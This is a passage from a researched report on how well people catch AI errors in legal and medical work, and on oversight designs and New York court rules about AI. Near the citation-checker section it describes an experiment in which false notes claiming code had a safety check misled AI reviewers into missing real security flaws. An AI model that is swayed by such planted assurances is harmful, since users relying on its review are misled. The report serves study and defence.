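|---|---|---|
| Draw a legal rule from five sources | 75 minutes | One group |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions from memory | 10 minutes | Nobody |
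| Apply the rule to a client's problem in a memo | 60 minutes | Nobody |
| Revise the memo | 20 minutes | Everyone |

Students who used AI for the first task worked faster, and their work was 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They also wrote better memos in the third task, when nobody had AI. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, says the advantage in the third task disappears after adjusting for how well students did on the first. He concludes that AI helped them understand the rule better, and that they still had that understanding in the third task.

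The final task went less well. Students with weaker memos tended to improve them with AI, but some of the strongest memos got worse. Schwarcz speculates that tired students with 20 minutes left deferred too much to the AI, whose small wording changes made the memos less precise. He adds that writers easily overlook ambiguity in their own text because they know what they meant.

Chance could produce the same pattern. A memo can get a high mark partly because the student worked unusually well that hour or the marker was generous, and the next version will then tend to score closer to the average whatever tool the student uses. Every student revised with AI, so there was no comparison group to show how much the best memos' scores would have fallen without it.

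The trial measured the quality of the memos, not how many AI errors the students caught. Someone who understands a rule well should be more likely to notice when a tool misstates it, so the first result is mildly encouraging. But the professors had told the AI group to read the sources and check the output against them, and there were only five sources. The result may not hold for a lawyer who pastes a tool's citations into a brief an hour before the deadline.

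If Schwarcz is right about the revisions, they are an example of silent error. The students had just written the memos and knew them better than any reviewer could, yet they submitted less precise versions. A lawyer who asks a tool only to polish a finished brief may think this is safe and check the result less.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reported a trial in which GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. In the later trial with Vincent AI and o1-preview, Schwarcz and colleagues also looked at hallucinations in the students' work. To calculate the share of hallucinations that students caught, they would also need to know how many the tools had produced.

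### How people respond to errors they can see

People lose trust in a tool when they see it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. Each participant saw one, three or five failures, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

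The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, since a tool that fails at something simple seems unpredictable. Bids were slightly lower after easy failures, at 23 cents compared with 25 after hard ones, but the difference was not significant. Easy failures did lower people's opinion of AI's usefulness more than hard ones did.

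The bids also changed less than the tool's record would justify. A tool that works nine times in ten makes a 50-cent reward worth 45 cents on average, and one that works half the time makes it worth 25. The bids fell by only 6 cents when the value fell by 20, and people bid far less than the best tool was worth. This may be partly because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and doubted they would do it well.

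The researchers pointed out every failure, so the experiment did not test whether people can detect errors, and errors that people don't notice can't lower their bids.

### Rejecting correct answers

Under-reliance, the opposite mistake, is rejecting correct AI output. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

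Doctors may also gain less from AI because they rely on it too little. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. The physicians may have dismissed good advice, or they may have asked poor questions and received worse advice than the model could give. A later trial found a modest improvement.

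When a tool is accurate, users can reject right answers more often than they accept wrong ones. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 7% of its right answers and accepted 80% of its wrong ones. If the same rates applied to a tool that is right 95% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers, users would accept about 40 of the 50 wrong ones and reject about 70 of the 950 right ones. Accepting a wrong answer can do more harm, however, because a lawyer who trusts a false citation may mislead a court, whereas one who doubts a sound citation usually loses only the few minutes it takes to look it up.

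### How far these results apply to real work

The studies of professionals are small. The trial in Pakistan had 22 doctors in each group, and the studies of mammograms and tumour cells had fewer than 30 participants each. Wrong advice influenced trained people in all of them, but the samples are too small to show precisely how much.

Experiments with planted errors could overstate or understate how many errors people catch at work. In the puzzle and diagnosis experiments, about half of the answers that researchers controlled were wrong, far more than a professional would expect from a good tool. That should have made people more suspicious than they are at work, where they may catch a smaller share of errors. But the experiments put no patients or clients at risk, and people may check more carefully when their work does. Researchers may also plant errors that are easier or harder to spot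 than the ones models make.

One trial in a real clinical setting gives some reason to doubt the laboratory results. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that software could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who did not. The researchers interpret this as strong evidence that doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. This finding doesn't show that doctors caught the chatbot's errors, because the notes would also look alike if its assessments usually matched what the doctors would have written anyway.

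The language models in these experiments are all old, but their age matters less when researchers plant the errors than when they test the model itself. Experiments with planted errors measure how people respond to wrong answers, and people have changed less than the models. Newer models make fewer errors, so users see wrong answers less often. It remains unclear whether users also accept a larger share of the wrong answers they see, and these experiments can't settle it.

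### What practising lawyers catch

None of these experiments measured how many AI errors practising lawyers catch. The legal trials used students and graded their work. Court decisions don't show this either, because they record only the errors that somebody found.

The results from doctors are a poor substitute. A radiologist has the mammogram in front of her, and someone solving a puzzle has all the facts needed to solve it. A lawyer who reads that a court reversed a sentence has to open another document to find out whether it did. For misdescribed cases, her catch rate is therefore roughly:

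catch rate = share of citations she checks against the source × share of errors she notices when she does

If she opens 30% of the judgments and notices 90% of the errors in those, she catches 27% overall.

The court cases suggest that errors often get through because lawyers don't check their sources adequately. The lawyer in *Farris* did not, and the three lawyers in *Lacey* found the false citations once they had to look. But the *Lacey* lawyers already knew there were errors, and some of the cited cases did not exist, so their success doesn't show how many subtle misdescriptions a lawyer would notice in routine work.

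Researchers could measure how often lawyers catch errors by asking 100 practising lawyers to each review a brief with one misdescribed holding, under a normal deadline and without knowing the study's purpose. If half of them caught it, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way. The researchers would also need to record which judgments each lawyer opened, to distinguish those who never looked at the case from those who read it and still missed the mistake.

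## Which oversight designs catch more errors

A lawyer catches a misdescribed case only if she opens the judgment and then notices the mistake. A review design can help with either step, by getting her to check more of the output or by making its errors easier to see. It can also cost her time and lead her to reject correct answers. Compared with simply showing people the AI's answer, the effect of a design is:

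change in right decisions = (share of AI answers that are wrong × gain on those) − (share that are right × loss on those)

A design that helps with an unreliable tool can therefore do more harm than good with a reliable one. The formula weights every wrong decision equally, so a firm that worries more about a false citation than a wasted hour should give the first term more weight.

Most tests of these designs used people recruited online, who may behave differently from professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the answers. Where experts did tasks like those in their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. Online experiments are therefore probably a better guide to how designs compare than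 to how many errors a professional would catch.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that people must think before they see or accept the AI's answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make people pause, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

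The original test with AI advice is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed photographs of meals to 199 American crowd workers, who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first. These are the results for choosing which ingredient to remove:

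| | No AI | AI's answer shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, but people who never saw the AI's answer still did much better. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering before seeing the AI's answer works better than waiting for it. On the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing did not significantly reduce how often people followed wrong advice.

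The averages also imply that forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right. People who saw its answer at once made the right choice about 72% of the time, compared with about 67% under forcing. Forcing gained 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong and lost about 5 on the rest, so the two effects nearly canceled out. If the same rates applied to a tool that is right 95% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about 4 points. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate and may be partly due to chance.

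Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted the AI more, or liked their design more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. If a firm lets its lawyers choose the interface they like best, they may therefore catch fewer errors.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) also tested the order of work, using professionals. The study randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see an AI's opinion on written cases either from the start or after recording their own. The AI then wrote a comparison of the two opinions. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those who answered first had scored 75% before seeing any AI output. Physicians who had the AI from the start also did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps.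 Answering first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the procedure.

The trial doesn't show how many AI errors either order would catch, because the researchers planted none and the AI by itself scored at least as well as the physicians who used it. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case first, but its supposedly independent analysis appeared to follow their answers. A lawyer who wants a second opinion from a model should keep her own view out of the prompt.

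Recording an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't fully protect a professional from wrong advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions before seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw both. But in 17 of the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician switched to a wrong answer. Every physician answered first, so there is no comparison with people who saw the AI's answer straight away.

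People can also hold on to their first answer too firmly. Rosbach and colleagues report that the pathologists who estimated tumour cells were reluctant to accept AI estimates that contradicted their first assessments, whether or not the AI was right.

A less intrusive option is to withhold the AI's recommendation and show only the evidence. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared this with showing recommendations in a study of 290 online participants. Both groups performed equally well, but those who saw recommendations needed less evidence to reach a judgement, which changed the kinds of mistakes they made. Experts were as susceptible as novices. This change can matter even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose two reviewers each misjudge 10 citations in 100. One wrongly accepts 8 and wrongly rejects 2, and the other does the reverse. The first lets four times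 as many false citations into the brief.

### Explaining the answer

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. In principle, a reader could use the explanation to spot a mistake. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 American adults recruited online. Participants answered factual questions that most people get wrong, with help from a fictional AI called Theta, whose answers were wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither:

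| Theta's answer came with | Participants right when Theta was right | Participants right when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| An explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Sources | 73% | 32% |
| An explanation and sources | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. They also made people more confident and less interested in asking a follow-up question, so an explanation of a wrong answer may keep people from asking the question that would have exposed the error.

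An explanation can help if checking it is easier than solving the problem, as following a proposed route through a maze is easier than finding one. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites research in which such explanations reduced over-reliance. An explanation of a court's holding meets this condition if it quotes the decisive passage and gives its location, because a lawyer can then read the passage in context. A general account of why the case supports her client adds to her reading without making the holding easier to check.

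Explanations sometimes expose an error by contradicting themselves. One of Theta's answers included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions like this. Participants who saw one of the three were right 30% of the time, compared with 17% for those who saw a consistent explanation of a wrong answer. The questions with contradictory explanations may also have been easier, so the contradictions may not explain the whole difference.

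Legal output can contain similar clues. Lexis+ AI, for example, contradicted itself in an answer about the fictional Judge Wilgarten. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions. Such software wouldn't catch the error in a memo that misdescribes a case consistently.

### Showing the sources

In the Theta experiment, adding sources to a bare answer improved people's accuracy both when Theta was right and when it was wrong, whereas most designs improve accuracy in one case and reduce it in the other. When Theta was wrong, people spent about 83 seconds on a question with sources and 53 seconds without them. When it was right, sources added only about 11 seconds, perhaps because people stopped sooner if the sources agreed with the answer.

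Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how reliable the tool is. Sources alone worked better when Theta was wrong, and having both worked better when it was right. At these rates, providing both leads to more right answers overall if the tool is right more than about 57% of the time. Almost any commercial legal tool should be right more often than that, but users would miss more of its errors than with sources alone.

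Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, even people who had opened a source were right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the sources may not explain the whole gap. In a smaller study, 16 people who talked through their thinking while a researcher watched opened sources far more often, which suggests that online participants may check less than people who know someone is watching.

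All of Theta's sources were real and relevant, so the experiment provides little evidence about misgrounded answers. The study of dermatology physicians is more relevant because its participants had to judge whether each citation supported the AI's answer, separately from whether they thought the answer was correct.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support the AI |
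|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians nearly always resisted a wrong answer when they found no support for it, but they usually gave up the right answer when they thought a citation supported the wrong one. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive citations, and a physician already inclined to believe the AI may have read its sources generously. The numbers in the second row are also small. Still, the results suggest that opening a source is not enough. A hurried lawyer may conclude that a judgment supports the brief because it discusses the right subject in similar words, as could happen with the *Anthony* decision cited in the *Farris* brief.

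### Marking uncertain passages

A tool can mark the parts of its answer most likely to be wrong, instead of asking people to check everything. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* with online participants who had to choose the car with more cargo space relative to its length.

Their first experiment showed how easily people missed an error without such marks. Participants who searched with a language model finished about twice as fast as those who used an ordinary search engine, and did equally well on easy comparisons. In the last task, the model tended to report one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down, and 47% of its users chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search. The two groups rated their tools equally reliable.

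In the second experiment, 120 crowd workers used a language model in one of three versions. The first had no highlighting, the second showed a number in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and the third also showed the more probable numbers in green. On the difficult task, 26% of people without highlighting chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. Highlighting led people to search again. Among those who began the difficult task by asking for a direct comparison, 15 of the 31 with highlighting ran a useful follow-up search, compared with 2 of the 19 without it. The extra searches took some time. Accuracy on the easy tasks was about the same with or without highlighting.

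The researchers arranged for the model's errors to come with low confidence. They gave it the correct measurements for everything except the first search in the difficult task. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to a good warning but doesn't test what happens when the model is confidently wrong.

Marking uncertain passages in AI output is most dangerous when an error goes unmarked. Some systems measure uncertainty by generating several answers and looking for disagreement, which fails if the model repeats the same false claim every time. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating uncertainty passage by passage, warns that readers may also assume somebody has checked the unmarked text. An unmarked misstatement of a holding could then seem safer than it would in a document with no marks at all.

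*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct output.

Another design withholds the AI's doubtful answers. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians using a diagnostic tool that replaced its inaccurate predictions with a message deferring to them. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, where a clinician misses a condition the patient has. A legal tool that omits doubtful points could similarly leave a lawyer thinking there is nothing to find.

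A long document may have too many confidence marks to follow up. *U-Lens*, an experimental interface, groups uncertain passages into a prioritized list of checks and suggests what to do about each. In a test, 18 participants with limited time to verify a text worked more efficiently and reported a lower workload with it than with plain confidence marks (Mei, Liu and colleagues, *U-Lens*, 2026).

Their interviews with 12 regular users of language models help explain why people need such guidance. Users who knew something about a subject could name the points they doubted, but those who knew little often distrusted the whole text and could not say what to check. A lawyer working outside her field may have the same difficulty.

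### Highlighting the original document

Highlighting can also mark important passages in the source, so that the reader works from the original words instead of a paraphrase. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, tested this with 206 law students, who had to find information in legal complaints (the documents that begin lawsuits) and judge the complaints' quality. Students had AI-generated highlighting, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither.

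Highlighting cut the time students needed by about 30% without a measurable loss of quality. The summary alone made no difference, and students were slower with both than with highlighting alone. Perhaps they spent time comparing the summary with the complaint. Two of the four researchers work at Thomson Reuters.

Nielsen and colleagues also describe a 2021 study that is closer to checking AI output. Two legally trained employees reviewed AI summaries of complaints for accuracy and style. When the software highlighted the words that had most influenced the summary, review time fell from 148 to 83 seconds per complaint. When it highlighted the words that also appeared in the summary, review time did not fall significantly. The first kind of highlighting also made the reviewers trust the summaries more, which helps only if the summaries are accurate.

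Neither study found that highlighting raises the catch rate. Highlighting could raise it indirectly if lawyers used the time they saved to read more judgments. But a reader who looks only at highlighted passages can miss a qualification on the next page, and any slant in the choice of passages will affect what she learns about the case.

### A second model that criticises or gathers evidence

A reviewer can also get help from another AI, such as CriticGPT, which OpenAI developed in 2024 to look for faults in AI output. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

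Jain and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, built an AI fact-checker and studied how it could help people. The checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and judged whether a sentence was accurate. They tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. To measure its confidence, they ran it 50 times on each sentence and calculated how often it reached its most common verdict.

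The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The majority view of online participants working without it was right about 80.6%. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less. The researchers therefore gave those 280 to people and let the AI decide the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Separate groups of online participants then did ten versions of the task, which varied in how much of the AI's work they showed. When the AI was right about one of the uncertain sentences, participants without help were right 71% of the time. Those who saw its search results and quotations were right 79% of the time, and those who also saw its reasoning and verdicts were right 84% to 86% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse than people with no help. Those who saw only quotations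 did no worse, and were right 64% of the time compared with 62% without help.

Showing people two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor harmed accuracy, perhaps because people ignored them. Only the version that showed the quotations significantly improved accuracy across the uncertain sentences. With the quotations, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy. A legal version could show the relevant passages from a judgment and leave the lawyer to decide, without an AI verdict, whether they support the brief.

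The system could miss silent errors because no person checked the sentences the AI was confident about. Based on the published figures, about 125 of those 1,638 sentences still had the wrong verdict, roughly three quarters of all the errors left at the end. A firm that sends only uncertain passages to its lawyers would also miss errors in the passages the AI was confident about.

The benefit also disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round, individual participants' accuracy without help rose from 75% to 83%. The quotations no longer improved their judgements of the uncertain sentences, and people did significantly worse when they saw the AI's full output with its confidence than when they had no help. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers need to keep adapting the assistance to the people who use it. Practising lawyers already know how to check a case, so their results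 may be closer to those of the later round than to those of the first.

### Automated citation checkers

A citation checker performs up to three tasks. It confirms that a case exists by comparing the name and reference with a database. It checks a quotation by searching the judgment for the words. It decides whether the case supports a claim by interpreting the judgment, usually with a language model, which can also make mistakes. Only the third task could have exposed the claim about *Perconti* in the corrected *Leiske* brief.

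Software has become fairly good at spotting citations that misdescribe a case, although GPT-5 raised many false alarms when it looked for the errors planted in appellate briefs. Newer models may do better, but misdescriptions are probably rarer in ordinary work than in a test, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings. Suppose a firm checks 1,000 citations, of which 20 misdescribe a case. A checker that finds 83% of these, as GPT-5 did in that test, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will produce about 17 correct warnings and 49 false ones.

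The checker could still be worth using. At ten minutes per judgment, a lawyer could follow up all 66 warnings in 11 hours, while reading every case would take about 167 hours. However, three misdescribed cases would remain among the 934 citations the checker passed, and a lawyer would have less reason to read those than without the checker.

An experiment on computer code suggests that false assurances are more harmful than false alarms. Liu and Gao asked AI models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes that appeared to come from another tool. Notes falsely stating that the code contained a necessary safety check lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Notes falsely stating that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

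Warning the models about the notes did not reliably help, and the instruction that had worked best failed on new examples. Adding a separate step that checked each note against the code and told the models which were false raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes were false. A second model's gain was half as large and not statistically significant. The experiment did not test people or legal documents, but it is a reason to be careful with a green tick beside a citation. The label "case found" accurately describes a check that the case exists, whereas "verified" could lead the next reader or model to skip the judgment that is still needed.

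### Planting errors to measure reviewers

The designs so far try to improve checking, but a firm also needs to know how well its checking works, and it can't learn that from its records of caught errors. One way to find out is to insert known errors into some drafts before review and count how many the reviewers find. The firm then removes any that remain before the draft leaves the office.

The same count gives an estimate of the real errors:

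estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ catch rate for planted errors

Suppose a firm plants 20 misstated holdings in a month's drafts. Reviewers catch 12 of them, a catch rate of 60%, and also find 9 real misstatements. The firm can estimate that the drafts contained 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 real misstatements, so about 6 got through. With only 20 planted errors, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, which puts the number of real misstatements between about 12 and 23. A small firm would need to combine several months of results to get a useful estimate.

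The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Invented cases would make reviewers look better than they are, so the firm should copy mistakes its tools have made. It can also plant omissions by deleting a controlling case from a sound memo, so that it knows exactly what is missing, which it normally does not.

Planting errors might improve checking as well as measure it. Payment and feedback together helped people reject wrong advice in the puzzle experiment, and planted errors would give lawyers similar feedback. The best time to start may be when a firm first adopts a tool, because early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. None of the experiments on oversight designs tested this in a working office, so it is unclear whether lawyers would stay more alert or just learn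 to recognise the planted errors. Planting errors also takes up reviewers' time and creates a small risk that one will reach a client.

### Three errors in one memo

An invented example shows which errors each design could catch. A council's lawyer asks an AI tool whether the council must offer an elderly woman more care at home. The tool summarises her care record and writes a memo with three faults:

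- It says that a court upheld a council's refusal of care in a similar case, although the court had overturned it.
- It omits a later appeal decision that controls the question.
- Its summary says that she manages well despite her limitations, whereas the same record with a man's name would have produced "poor mobility" and "no care package".

None of the experiments used these three errors together, so the likely results below come from how each design works:

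| Design | Misstated holding | Missing appeal decision | Gender-slanted summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer decides first | Only if she already knows or reads the case | Yes, if her own research finds it | May correct this summary, if she reads the record first |
| AI explains its answer | Unlikely, unless it contradicts itself | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Links to sources | Yes, if she reads how the case ended | No, because there is no link to it | May correct this summary |
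| Marks on uncertain text | Only if the model was unsure | No, because there is no text to mark | Unlikely, as each sentence may be accurate |
| Highlighting in the original | Yes, if it marks the outcome | No | May correct this summary, if it marks her needs |
| Second model that finds evidence | Often | Possibly, if it searches beyond the memo | May correct this summary, unless it shares the slant |
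| Citation checker | Often, if it reads the judgment | Only if the decision affects a case the memo cites | No |
| Planted errors | Measures how often reviewers miss such errors | The same, if the firm plants omissions | No, if reviewers see one file at a time |

The misstated holding is the easiest of the three to catch because the memo cites the document that disproves it. Most of the designs have the lawyer, or another model, check that document.

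To find the missing decision, someone has to search without relying on the memo. The lawyer could spend 20 minutes on her own research before opening it, or give a second model the legal question without the first model's answer. Neither method is guaranteed to find the decision, and two models that search the same database in similar ways may both miss it.

Several designs might lead the lawyer to correct the woman's summary. If the lawyer reads the record first, she may notice that the summary plays down the woman's poor mobility. But this would look like an ordinary omission, so the lawyer would have no reason to connect it with gender, and the council would go on using the tool for everyone else.

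The council has to compare many outputs, ideally with a counterfactual test, because reading one file more closely would not reveal the slant. It should do this before social workers start using the tool and again whenever the supplier changes the model. If the test finds a slant, the council can switch models or ask the supplier to fix it. Either step would also help people whose summaries no lawyer will read.

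## Court and legal rules that rely on human review

Most courts let whoever signs a document decide how to check the AI output in it, rather than requiring a particular method. New York is a useful example because it has more resident lawyers than any other American state, and its court system has published its rules and the reasoning behind them.

### New York's rule for court papers

New York's court rule on AI, 22 NYCRR Part 161, took effect on 1 June 2026 in every court of the New York State Unified Court System. Its text appears in the court system's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026). Under the rule, lawyers and people representing themselves may use AI to prepare briefs, affidavits and other papers, and courts should not require them to disclose this. Judges may still adopt their own rules on AI, and Part 161 encourages those who do to use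 a model rule.

Under the model rule, anyone who uses an AI tool must understand its capabilities and limitations. They must also read the filing closely and personally verify that it has "no fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". By signing, they certify that they have done this and that nothing in the filing is invented. If either statement is false, the judge may sanction them.

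This wording covers invented cases more clearly than misdescribed ones. A real case cited for something the court never held is not a fictitious case, although a judge might treat the false holding as fictitious "other material". The lawyer would still be responsible for the error, because her signature already certifies that the paper contains no frivolous legal argument, and professional rules forbid false statements of law. But a lawyer who used the model rule as a checklist might check only that each case exists.

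The New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) explains why its advisory committee opposed compulsory disclosure of AI use. The committee saw no need for disclosure if the signer has reviewed the paper properly. It also feared that individual judges would adopt conflicting rules, as some federal judges had, and discourage useful applications of AI.

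New York's rules still conflict. Lebovits (2026), in *AI and the Courts*, lists five of his fellow judges who require lawyers to disclose AI use. One of them, Justice Aaron Maslow, wants to know which tool they used and which passages it affected. He also requires lawyers to report hallucinations in the other side's papers. State legislators have introduced a bill that would require an affidavit about AI use, according to New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*

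### The policy for judges and court staff

Judges and court employees have had stricter rules since October 2025. The New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires them to complete training before using generative AI and to use only approved products. Approval means a product is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task. The policy calls general-purpose AI unsuitable for legal research and writing, and it bars judges from delegating decisions to any tool. ChatGPT was on the original list of approved products, but by May 2026 the court system had removed it and blocked it on court devices, as Lebovits reports.

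Barring a tool from a task can prevent errors that a reviewer would miss. For the tasks it allows, the policy relies on review, and users must make sure that AI-generated content does not reflect unfair bias or stereotypes. A careful reader can remove an offensive sentence, but the slanted care summaries in Rickman's study would have looked normal to someone reading one file. The policy does not require the court system to compare outputs across many cases.

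### Checking in proportion to the tool and the task

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, is national guidance on how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. It is advisory, but New York's guidance draws on it. Under the opinion, a lawyer must reasonably understand the tool, and how much she must check its output depends on the tool and the task. She may check less if earlier experience gives her "a reasonable basis for relying on its results".

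Mississippi's bar adopted this passage word for word, and National Law Review calls the guidance wrong. One problem is that a lawyer's experience includes only the errors she noticed. Suppose she has used a tool for 100 memos, 20 of which misdescribe a case, and she caught 5 of the 20. She thinks the tool is right 95% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. If she then checks half as much, she may catch only two or three bad memos in the next 100 and conclude that the tool has improved.

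### Rules that assume known error rates

Williams, who works for a New York appeals court and the University at Buffalo, argues that lawyers cannot properly meet these duties without evidence that nobody has:

| Duty | What the lawyer would need to know |
|---|---|
| Understand the tool's limits | How often it fails at this task |
| Check in proportion to the tool and task | Where it is weak, and how serious its errors are |
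| Review before relying on the output | How often reviewers catch its errors |

New York's guidance repeatedly calls for this evidence. Training materials tell lawyers to find out whether a tool has a known error rate, and a bar association report advises legal aid organisations to establish one themselves. The state bar's ethics committee acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks were unavailable, but told lawyers to vet tools for reliability and accuracy.

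Williams's main criticism is that institutions substitute procedure for the missing evidence. They write policies, require training, run small private trials and have people certify that they reviewed the output. These steps are easy to document, but they don't show how many errors get through. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in Mississippi, a firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of them filed documents containing hallucinations. The court ordered that lawyer to attend AI training.

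*Withers* is weaker evidence for this argument than Williams suggests. Williams says the policy did not specify how much checking the tool and task required, but lawyers don't need an error rate to know they should look up a case before citing it. The lawyer in *Withers* may have ignored the policy, as the lawyer in *Leiske* ignored his firm's. The argument is stronger against Opinion 512, because lawyers can't safely reduce their checks without knowing what they are likely to miss.

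Williams wants computer scientists and lawyers to build shared tests for each legal task, and software that offices can run on their own documents. He cites technology-assisted review as a precedent, which courts have accepted for more than a decade because lawyers can measure how many relevant documents it finds. Drafting is harder to test because it often has no agreed correct answer.

### What reading every cited case would miss

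A lawyer could avoid much of this problem by reading every case she cites, since she would then not need to know how often the tool misdescribes cases. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), published in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, argues that this checking is not a new duty, because lawyers already have to verify work by junior colleagues and experts.

This works well for cited cases. It would have exposed the false holdings in *Farris* and *Leiske* if the lawyers had read closely enough. It does not help with false rules that have no citation, such as those Westlaw's tool sometimes took from overruled cases.

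It also does not reveal an omission, such as a missing appellate decision that controls the question. New York's professional rules require a lawyer to tell the court about controlling authority against her client, but only if she knows of it. The model rule does not fill this gap, because a missing case is not fabricated material.

A summary can be slanted even when every sentence in it matches the record, so a lawyer may miss the slant even if she has the original. Reading the whole record first would help her judge the client's needs, but would take much of the time the summary was meant to save.

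### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that this trade-off often leaves AI with negligible value for lawyers. The more efficient the tool, the more important it becomes to check its work by hand. In simplified form:

net time saved = time saved by using AI − extra time spent checking

He presents this as a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), a summary for general readers. His reasons are that models cannot determine whether their statements are true, that users can't see how a model reaches an answer, and that lawyers must stand by the accuracy of their work.

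Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives the example of an AI tool that completes ten hours' worth of legal research with about 25 citations. Checking that every case exists and supports its claim might take eight hours or more, an unmeasured estimate that works out to about 19 minutes per case.

Slaw objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long lawyers take to check AI research compared with ordinary research. It argues that a lawyer who finds 25 cases herself also has to read them, so AI does not add that work. It also says that many litigators copy citations from old briefs without reading the cases. Checking AI output properly would take them longer than their current practice, but only because they were neglecting an existing duty. A reader replied in a comment that AI does add work, because a lawyer may spend a long time searching for a case that does not exist.

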